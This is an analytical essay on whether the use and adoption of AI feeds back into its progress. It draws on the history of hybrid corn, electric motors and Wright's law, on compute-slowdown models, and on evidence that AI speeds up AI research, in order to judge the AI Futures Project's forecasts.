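The AI Futures Project builds mathematical models of AI progress, and its forecasts account for some slowdowns but not others. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the December 2025 version, the project assumed that compute and research staff would grow more slowly than they had recently, because chip production, investment, recruitment and energy supply are all limited. Lower projections for compute and staff made its forecast date for a similar milestone about a year later.

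The AI Futures Project was less clear about governments. In its Q2.5 2026 timelines update, it admits that it had not made clear whether its dates were for when milestones would actually appear or when they would appear if nobody held AI back. Its supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed that they did not. The forecasters have now agreed to assume that AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", which they consider more informative than weighing different degrees of slowdown.

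The confusion makes earlier dates harder to interpret. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Readers could not be sure whether either date allowed for government intervention. The shift measures a change in his view of the technology only if he made the same assumption about intervention both times.

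The new condition isn't purely technical either. The model uses projections of actual compute growth, which depend on how much money investors are likely to provide. If investors lost confidence, the forecast would therefore be wrong, whereas if legislators imposed a slowdown, it would no longer apply. One of the project's three ways of estimating how far off the Automated Coder is also uses AI companies' revenue, which is a consequence of capability.

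If the United States and China agreed to the slowdown that Kokotajlo recommends, the project could still rerun its model assuming less compute. The model now simulates the leading company's training runs explicitly, partly so that the project can estimate the effects of such policies.

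## Does using a technology change how fast it improves?

People have used AI systems widely for only a few years, which is too short a time to show how use affects progress over decades. Seed corn, electric motors, solar panels and wartime weapons have longer records. Some of this history supports forecasting capabilities separately from consequences, because people took decades to adopt inventions that already worked. But it also contains evidence that making and using a technology improves it. If so, a forecaster who ignores adoption will get later capabilities wrong.

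Most of the numerical evidence is about unit cost, such as the price of a transistor or of a watt of solar capacity. Lower cost does not always mean greater capability, but many capability milestones, including high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), have a price limit, so anything that lowers costs brings them closer.

### Hybrid corn and the electric motor

Hybrid corn comes from crossing inbred lines of the plant. It yields roughly 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary corn, and American farmers began planting it commercially in the early 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, the first major study of diffusion by an economist, fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land under hybrid seed in each area:

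share at time t = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

The curve is S-shaped. Adoption starts slowly, is fastest at half its final level, and then levels off. K is that final level, or ceiling, b is the slope (the speed of the switch), and a sets when the switch begins. With a slope of 1, an area takes four years to go from 12 to 88 per cent of its ceiling, and with a slope of 0.5 it takes eight.

Griliches found that profit explained much of the difference between areas in how fast farmers switched to hybrid corn. A 15 per cent gain in yield is worth 7.5 extra bushels an acre where the land yields 50 bushels, but only 3 where it yields 20, and farmers on the better land switched faster. Profit also affected the share of land eventually planted with hybrids. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that by 1959 nearly all corn land in most of the Corn Belt was planted with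 hybrids, while the share in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota had levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent.

The fit of the curve does little to explain why farmers took so long. David (2003) points out in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* that Griliches gave no theoretical reason for using a logistic curve and did not explain why farmers didn't all switch at once. A few years after Griliches, the economist Edwin Mansfield derived the same curve by assuming that news of an invention spreads like an infection between people who meet at random. David preferred models in which everyone is fully informed and some potential users wait because the invention does not yet pay for them.

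Breeders had to develop hybrid seed separately for each locality, to suit its growing season, pests and diseases, and good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Much of what looked like slow adoption by southern farmers was therefore a missing capability, since nobody could yet sell them a seed that did well on their land. This weakens the apparent support for forecasting capabilities separately from their consequences, which rested on breeders first producing a better seed and economists then working out how quickly farmers would buy it.

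The order in which breeders served these areas depended heavily on expected sales. Griliches took the year in which an area planted a tenth of its corn land with hybrids as the year good seed became available there. Although this measure is based on adoption, its dates agreed closely with those on which hybrids first clearly beat ordinary corn in yield trials (a rank correlation of 0.93). Areas with denser corn planting got their seed earlier (a rank correlation of 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast). Someone forecasting when a hybrid suited to Alabama would exist therefore had to consider how much seed Alabama's farmers were likely to buy. Public research also had an influence. Research stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin started early and achieved more than the size of their states' corn crops would suggest.

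Factories took longer to adopt the electric motor than Corn Belt farmers took to adopt hybrid seed. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the motor's first use for driving factory machinery to about 1883. Factories then used a steam engine or water wheel to turn long iron shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The larger gains came when engineers gave small groups of machines, and eventually single machines, their own motors, which made it possible to rearrange the factory.

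The electric motor's share of American factory power rose from under 5 per cent in 1899 to 25 per cent in 1909, 55 per cent in 1919 and about 80 per cent in 1929, calculated from the horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*. Manufacturing output per hour of work grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and 3.1 per cent afterwards, according to Devine. Paul David made this history famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), where he suggested that computers might be just as slow to raise productivity.

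An engineer in 1885 could have correctly predicted how good motors would become and still been wrong by decades about when they would affect industry. That is a strong reason to study adoption separately, but it is not evidence that motors would have improved at the same rate if nobody had bought them. Slow adoption may even leave more time for use to influence later versions.

Demand for electric light gave the Edison company a reason to promote electric motors, because its generators served lamps at night and had power to spare by day. Before 1885, direct-current motors usually delivered less than one horsepower. That year, Frank Sprague introduced larger motors that ran on the company's circuits, and the company encouraged customers to use them.

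### Inventions that change while they spread

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that a new technology improves after it goes on sale, as its users gain experience and report problems. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) credits him with a strong challenge, beginning in 1972, to the assumption of many researchers who study how technologies spread that an invention is finished by then. The old technology often improves too, because its makers are under pressure. Sailing ships, for example, became much more productive in the nineteenth century while competing with steamships. The date at which a new technology surpasses an old one can therefore depend on how the old one's makers respond.

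Inventions also tend to work poorly at first. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, Rosenberg describes the ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, which filled a room more than 100 feet long and depended on 18,000 vacuum tubes. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, saw no large market for computers. Rosenberg thinks Watson may have been right about machines like the ENIAC, but Watson overlooked how much computers would improve. Rosenberg also says that around 80 per cent of spending on research and development went to improving existing products, and he concludes that technological change "can hardly be characterized as exogenous".

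The 80 per cent figure only partly supports him. It shows that companies mostly work on what they already sell, presumably because it brings in money. But to judge how much feedback matters, a forecaster would also need to know how much of the improvement would have happened with half the sales, which the figure doesn't show.

In some of Rosenberg's examples, people learned more about a product that hadn't itself changed. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions and later for more than twenty complaints, including high blood pressure and bleeding in the gut. The drugs could have helped those patients from the start, but doctors learned this largely by prescribing them. A forecaster would count the new treatments as progress that came from use if capability means what experts know how to do, but as the discovery of an existing capability if it means what the drug could do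 in principle.

Expected progress can also slow adoption. In *On technological expectations* (1983, first published 1976), Rosenberg argued that a company's decision to buy a technology depends on what it expects the technology to become. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and would save a company $30,000 a year. If the company expects an equally good machine to cost $60,000 next year, waiting would lose it $30,000 in savings but take $40,000 off the price. The company would do better to wait, even though today's machine would pay for itself. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument.

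Hall gives a related reason for delay. Buyers can rarely recover the money and time they spend adopting a technology, so when the benefits are uncertain, keeping the choice open has some value. If makers learn mainly by producing, customers who wait for a better machine also slow its improvement by reducing production.

### Wright's law and the calendar

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed a formula for the cost of making aeroplanes that analysts have since applied to many other products:

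cost = a·X^(−b)

X is cumulative production, the total number of units that manufacturers have made so far. The constant a sets the starting level of cost, and b measures how strongly cost falls as X grows. If cost falls by 20 per cent whenever X doubles, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. The usual explanation is learning by doing, in which workers and engineers find better methods as they make more units.

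If Wright's law describes cause and effect, adoption feeds back into cost. In the two-equation model above, π₂₁ is then not zero, and a forecaster can't predict the cost of solar panels without predicting how many people will buy them. The rival hypothesis is that cost falls by a steady percentage each year, however much is produced. Economists often call this a generalised Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's prediction about computer chips.

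It is surprisingly hard to tell the two apart. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that X = X₀e^(gt), where g is the growth rate. Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = a·(X₀e^(gt))^(−b) = (a·X₀^(−b))·e^(−bgt)

The part in brackets is a constant, so cost falls exponentially with time at the rate bg, exactly as the time trend predicts. As long as production grows at a steady rate, both formulas fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind will not help an analyst choose between them.

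The two hypotheses give different predictions when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose a product costs $100, its cost has fallen by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, and production doubles cumulatively every two years until year 8. Over those eight years, the cost falls by about 10.6 per cent a year to $41. Suppose each doubling then takes four years. Doublings can slow like this without a fall in sales. If annual sales stayed flat from year 8, the next doubling would take about three and a half years and the one after it almost seven.

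| Year | Cumulative production (start = 1) | Cost if only time matters | Cost if time and experience matter equally | Cost if only experience matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 4 | 4 | $64 | $64 | $64 |
| 8 | 16 | $41 | $41 | $41 |
| 12 | 32 | $26 | $29 | $33 |
| 16 | 64 | $17 | $21 | $26 |
| 20 | 128 | $11 | $15 | $21 |

The three explanations give identical costs up to year 8. After that, under Wright's law, in which only experience matters, the cost falls by 5.4 per cent a year instead of 10.6. By year 20 it is about twice as high as it would be if only time mattered. As with the spending slump, perfect forecasts based only on time up to year 8 would not have shown that sales were irrelevant.

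The economist William Nordhaus warned in 2009 that this problem makes estimates of learning too high. In the table's middle case, experience accounts for half of the decline, so a doubling of production lowers cost by about 10.6 per cent, but an analyst who credits the whole decline to experience will report 20 per cent. Nordhaus was concerned that climate policy models would then favour technologies whose learning rates analysts had overestimated.

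Causation can also run from cost to production. Suppose advances in other industries lower a product's cost by 10 per cent a year, and sales grow by 40 per cent a year, partly because the product keeps getting cheaper. An analyst who plotted cost against cumulative production would find that cost fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling, even though production had no effect on cost.

### How well cost trends predict

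Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law, the time trend and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Wright's law forecast most accurately, with the time trend close behind.

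They also found that the two formulas performed about equally well because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the formulas coincide under that condition. Few of the technologies saw a large fall in annual production. The sample therefore contained little evidence that could distinguish between the formulas, so the near-tie is only weak evidence against feedback.

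Wright's law had an advantage in this test because it predicts cost from production, and the researchers gave it the actual production figures. A forecaster would have to predict those too. Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula from Nordhaus that combines time and experience. It fitted past data well but produced large, erratic errors on later data. They attributed this partly to the difficulty of separating the effects of time and experience.

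Forecast errors grow with the number of years ahead. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio between predicted and actual cost, and found that the square root of this error rose by about 0.025 for each further year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The typical error therefore grew from a factor of two to a factor of about five in ten years.

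Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used only the time trend, and asked how far a forecaster should trust it. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. In the simplest version of the model, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is

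K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of past yearly changes from which the forecaster estimated the drift. The first term in the brackets comes from new shocks, and the second from having misjudged the drift. With five past changes, the bracket is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for a forecast ten years ahead. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is then five times as large.

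Farmer and Lafond tested a version of this model, in which successive shocks are correlated, on 53 technologies. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility and how far ahead each forecast was, the errors followed roughly the same distribution throughout. This let them attach probabilities to a forecast for a single technology, such as a 5 per cent chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Trends sometimes broke, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. The trends differed greatly between technologies. The price of coal has shown no long-term direction in 150 years, nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive, and solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013.

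Given these results, a forecaster can use the time trend, with suitably wide error margins, without studying society in detail or knowing why costs changed. The margins already include the effects of any booms, slumps and new laws that affected the technologies in the sample. They are less reliable when adoption changes in a way that has few precedents in the sample.

Knowing future production improves forecasts less than Wright's law might suggest. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Wright's law with the time trend again, this time with both in random-walk form, and found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. Where the time trend was badly wrong, Wright's law was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. So most of the large errors came from something other than an unexpected change in production, at least in industries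 where production kept growing.

Analysts who use Wright's law have to forecast adoption explicitly. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of rocket launches, estimates that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. This assumes that payload keeps growing by 13.3 per cent a year, as it did between 2010 and 2025. The study also includes slower and faster scenarios. If demand were weaker and payload grew at half that rate, the same curve would give about $1,000 in 2040.

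### Wartime production as an experiment

To separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, researchers need production to change for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer, 2022) analyses such a case, American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces needed weapons to fight the war and would have ordered them whether or not they were getting cheaper, so falling costs are unlikely to have caused the rise in production.

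The war also helps separate the effect of experience from that of time, because output first rose and then declined, according to a talk summary from INET Oxford, an economics research institute. When orders fell, experience accumulated more slowly, so costs should have kept falling at the same rate if only time mattered, and more slowly if only experience did. Lafond and colleagues estimated both effects together using an unusually large dataset covering many products, whereas earlier studies had mostly looked closely at a few. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the passage of time.

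This is better evidence of feedback than well-fitting experience curves, but it comes from an extraordinary period, when governments guaranteed sales and manufacturers were under great pressure to produce more. Some of the improvement that the researchers attribute to time could also have come from production, if engineers who solved a problem in one product shared the solution with makers of another. And the study measures the cost of making things that engineers already knew how to make, but learning to build a bomber for half the price may not speed up the development of the jet engine.

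If time and experience contributed equally to the fall in cost of the product in the table, growth in production would matter, but less than Wright's law alone implies. On the original trend, the cost falls to $17 in year 16. If sales slow after year 8, the cost reaches $17 late in year 18 with equal shares, and in year 24 if only experience matters. A forecaster who ignored adoption would be wrong by almost three years in the first case and eight in the second.

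## How far does the use of AI drive its further development?

Researchers can trace the routes by which using AI might improve it, although AI has no equivalent of the wartime orders, which rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. Developers buy compute with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers. AI systems do part of the work of AI research. Users also produce data and run into faults, which helps developers see what to fix. There is good evidence that money buys compute and that compute matters. The evidence about AI's role in research is growing fast but is ambiguous, and there is very little evidence about data from users.

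### Revenue, investors and compute

OpenAI has described its business as a cycle in which compute produces better models, better models bring in more users, and revenue from those users pays for more compute. Spending has grown as this account implies. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year. Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its spending, at about tenfold a year for several years, though the AI Futures Project expects that to slow soon.

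Both companies have promised to spend far more. By September 2026, Anthropic had committed $517 billion to compute and OpenAI $750 billion, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic's commitments are about thirteen times its yearly spending at the third-quarter rate, so it can meet them only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep expecting it to. Expected adoption therefore affects compute years before the adoption happens. A bad year for sales could also cost a developer investment as well as revenue, because investors would expect less from later years.

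### What a compute slowdown would do

METR tracks AI progress by a system's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

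Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A measures how efficiently training methods use that compute. The lower equation describes how those methods improve. E is the compute researchers use for experiments, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. Because β is positive, each further percentage gain in A takes more experimental compute than the last.

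If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also take F to be a power law with exponent γ, and assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute. The two equations then reduce to one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This slowdown is larger than in the earlier toy example, where methods kept improving at the old rate after spending stopped rising. Here, a company that stops adding compute also can't run enough experiments to keep improving its methods at that rate.

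To turn this into dates, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, partly from tax filings. For the years up to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending projections, which depend on revenue forecasts that may be badly wrong. In those projections, compute grows at roughly its earlier rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Delay compared with extending the past trend |
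|---|---|
| One-week tasks, half of them completed | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, half of them completed | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80 per cent completed | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, half of them completed, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

The slowdown delays harder milestones more because systems reach the easier ones mostly before it begins. A forecaster who ignored revenue would therefore predict the nearest milestones well but the distant ones badly.

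Whitfill and colleagues tested the upper equation on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share the same methods but differ in training compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude, but flattened a little at the top. The table includes its last row because of this flattening. The researchers do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

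The test also does not check the lower equation. Compute and research staff both grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, so we cannot tell from the data whether compute, staff or simply the passage of time improved the methods. For the same reason, Wright's law cannot be separated from a time trend when production grows steadily. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute drove the improvement. When they also allowed for researchers, and assumed that hiring continued as before, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

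METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts a milder effect, in which limits on compute slow the trend somewhat but developers make up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms. It also predicts that AI systems will automate a substantial part of AI research once their time horizons reach tens of hours. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen, so the delays they project apply only until AI systems can improve AI software fast enough to sustain progress without more hardware.

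### AI systems as AI researchers

A company that uses its own models to write code and run experiments has adopted AI, even if it has no customers. Several people have tried to measure how much this speeds up the company's work. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa bases a calculation on Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. METR has also compared estimates from people who use the tools. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from spring 2026, gives an outsider's figure for the speedup in research engineering.

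| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor at Anthropic | 8 times |
| Self-reported productivity, from Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model | about 4 times |
| Self-reported productivity, from a METR study | about 2 times |
| Kwa's inference from the code figure | more than 2 times |
| Outside estimate for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026 |

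The reported gains from AI are smaller for measures closer to research output. An engineer with an AI assistant may write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. People are also poor judges of their own speed-up. In METR's trial of early 2025 tools, AI slowed down experienced open-source developers, who believed it had sped them up. METR reported in February 2026 that newer models did speed developers up, but that it had trouble running the trial because developers who expected AI to help them most were less willing to take part and risk working without it.

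Even a large gain in coding speed may do little for research if engineers then have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Choosing better experiments would get more out of the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models make those choices on eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or training a small language model. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run had 40 hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard.

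A model scored 2 if it reached the same result as the expert with half the computing time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The leading models' score doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

Put into the equation for methods, a score of this kind multiplies E. If s is the quality of the choices, research proceeds as though the laboratory had s × E of experimental compute, and the long-run growth of A becomes

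growth of A = (λ/β) × (growth of E + growth of s)

A quantity that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is two and a half times the growth from tripling compute. If AI systems made all the choices in a laboratory and the TasteVal trend held there, better choices would drive progress more than OpenAI's growth in spending does. Jaffe and Sherburn did a more careful version of this calculation with the AI Futures Project's model. The probability that improving research judgement alone could sustain accelerating progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations.

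The trend may not carry over directly to work at a leading laboratory. The tasks need one chip and give quick, clear scores, while a leading laboratory runs thousands of chips and often has no agreed measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the scores of the two models they tried fell by half or more, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The tests also leave out choosing the problem, which is a large part of research judgement.

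The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly than the efficiency of reaching them, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching results that a good expert could also reach. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so the tasks may not require invention.

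AI systems still direct a minority of the work inside the laboratories. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of its research compute in one week of July 2026. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

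### OpenAI's loss record

If AI systems were speeding up AI research, the effect might show in the performance of new models. In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict a sample of the company's own code that they had not seen. The measure, called pretraining loss, describes a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, and a lower loss is better. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

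The timing is consistent with AI systems having begun to contribute to research, but also with a more mundane explanation. In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, in a model that appeared around March 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which gives gw's account some support. The slow early slope therefore includes a long stall, which makes whatever followed look fast. If gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly as the backlog of research runs out, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve.

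Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Loss can also change without a matching change in measured capability. METR observed in December that the recent break in OpenAI's loss trend does not appear in two broad capability indices, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

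Progress in AI capabilities has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of forum comments begun in 2024, dates OpenAI's acceleration to mid-to-late 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount about a year later. Many people credit coding agents for that, but nostalgebraist suggests Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. On present evidence, AI systems are probably speeding up AI research, but nobody outside the laboratories can say by how much.

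### If methods matter more than scale

Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Vladimir Nesov notes in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the strongest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

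Performing 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $170 million, less than 2 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. This estimate assumes that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the work takes about 70 million chip-hours, and that each hour costs $2.50, the price that Jaffe and Sherburn use.

This weakens one link between revenue and capability. If customers deserted Anthropic, it could still afford to train models of this size. Kaplan nonetheless calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers also need it to run experiments, which is how they find better methods. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of research compute. A fall in revenue would mostly affect the other nine-tenths, leaving researchers able to try fewer ideas. That damage would take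 longer to show than a cancelled training run.

The use of AI inside laboratories matters more if AI progress comes mainly from methods than if it comes mainly from larger training runs. In the first case, an AI system that designed good experiments would improve the main source of progress, while in the second it would save a company some money and change little else. If progress does come mainly from methods, a forecaster needs to know more about how a few thousand researchers use AI, which companies treat as a trade secret, and less about how many insurers buy it.

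### What users show developers

When a claims handler corrects an AI system's decision, the insurer gets a better decision, and the developer may get an example to train on. Complaints and cancelled contracts also show developers which faults matter to customers. Rosenberg's account of other technologies suggests that such information should be valuable, and there is some evidence that developers' own tests miss many faults. METR found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the code that AI agents had written for a popular benchmark and that had passed its automatic tests.

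This shows that users notice things that tests do not detect. Nobody seems to have measured whether developers can use what users notice to build better models, or how much faster those models then improve. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model does not treat data separately, and in effect assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, guesses that including data would make the forecast dates somewhat later.

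A laboratory's own staff can probably supply much of this information for programming and AI research, since they use the systems all day, but they are poor substitutes for nurses or claims handlers. If data from users matters, slow adoption should hold back capabilities in medicine and insurance more than in coding. Forecasting capabilities separately from consequences would then be safer for AI programmers than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has to cover every task.

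### Models that close the loops

Tom Davidson built two of these loops into a compute-centric model of AI takeoff that he published in 2023, when he worked for Open Philanthropy. Its central variable is effective compute, and the amount in the largest training run determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. Two links run back from that share to effective compute. Once AI is impressive enough, investors put money into chips and training at a faster rate. AI systems also join the research effort, so the equation for methods becomes, in outline,

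dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

where R is research effort by people and machines together, and rises with the share of tasks that AI can do. If AI took over half of the tasks in a research project, for example, the human staff could put twice as much work into the other half. Davidson's median estimate was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. If one cuts the link from AI to R, research effort grows only as fast as companies can hire, and the same journey takes longer. Cutting the link to investment delays it further.

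Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models AI development as part of the whole economy. Compute and algorithms determine which tasks AI can automate, automation raises output, and the economy can invest part of the extra output in more compute, which feeds back into AI development. Investment is endogenous, meaning that the model calculates it from conditions in the simulated economy. Adjustment costs make rapid expansion expensive, which delays the feedback. If a user fixed investment in advance, automation would still raise output, but none of the extra output would fund more compute. AI would then reach each capability on the same date whether or not it had made the economy richer, so its capabilities could be forecast completely separately from their economic consequences.

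Neither model is evidence that the feedback is strong, because the modellers built it into their equations. The models do show how far a forecast date moves when someone changes an assumption about investment or research.

The AI Futures Project now uses consequences of AI in another way, to estimate how far off a capability is. Its favoured measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters track the uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals:

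months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

In mid-2026, Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028. This estimate depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. If it were 1.2, the top of the range in METR's trial, the wait would be 33 months. Kokotajlo relied partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. He used a longer doubling time than the surveys imply, partly in deference to two other researchers who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

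The project's other new method starts from revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is a sign of capability here, whereas in *GATE* extra output helps to increase capability. That sign can be misleading. If a price war halved revenue, the forecast would put the Automated Coder further away, although the models would be as good as before.

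Kokotajlo found it striking that his estimates based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all arrived at nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he guessed the inputs for all three, and the project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured the views they already held.

### Could laboratories carry on without customers?

A defender of forecasting capabilities separately can reply that a few well-funded laboratories could advance for years with little outside adoption. They already have the researchers, the chips and AI models that help with the work, and training is cheap by their standards. If so, a forecaster could predict capability without asking whether insurers or hospitals will buy the products.

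The argument that investors could fund AI development without sales was strong in 2023, when a single rich backer could have covered Anthropic's $433 million of compute spending. Holding that spending at its present $40 billion a year for three years would cost $120 billion, which a group of very large investors might provide. If it kept quadrupling each year, it would cost more than $3 trillion over the same period, and it is hard to see who would pay that for products nobody was buying. The companies' huge commitments to buy compute add no funding, because they are bills the companies have agreed to pay.

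A laboratory without customers could continue developing AI, but probably not at the recent pace. Suppose each dollar buys 40 per cent more compute every year. Compute then grows 5.6-fold a year if spending quadruples annually, but only 1.4-fold if spending stays flat, which is about a fifth as fast on a logarithmic scale. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, flat spending would make the time horizon double every three years instead of every seven months.

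Two things could reduce this loss. Some of the $40 billion presumably pays for chips that serve customers, and a laboratory that lost those customers could move the chips to research, though only once. AI systems that choose experiments better would also make up for missing compute, and would continue to do so as they improved. If the TasteVal trend held in real laboratories, it could offset the whole loss. The defender's conclusion about customers would then hold, but capability would still depend on how fast the laboratories themselves hand their research over to AI, and a forecaster would have to predict that.

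## Have regulation and public opposition changed what technologies can do?

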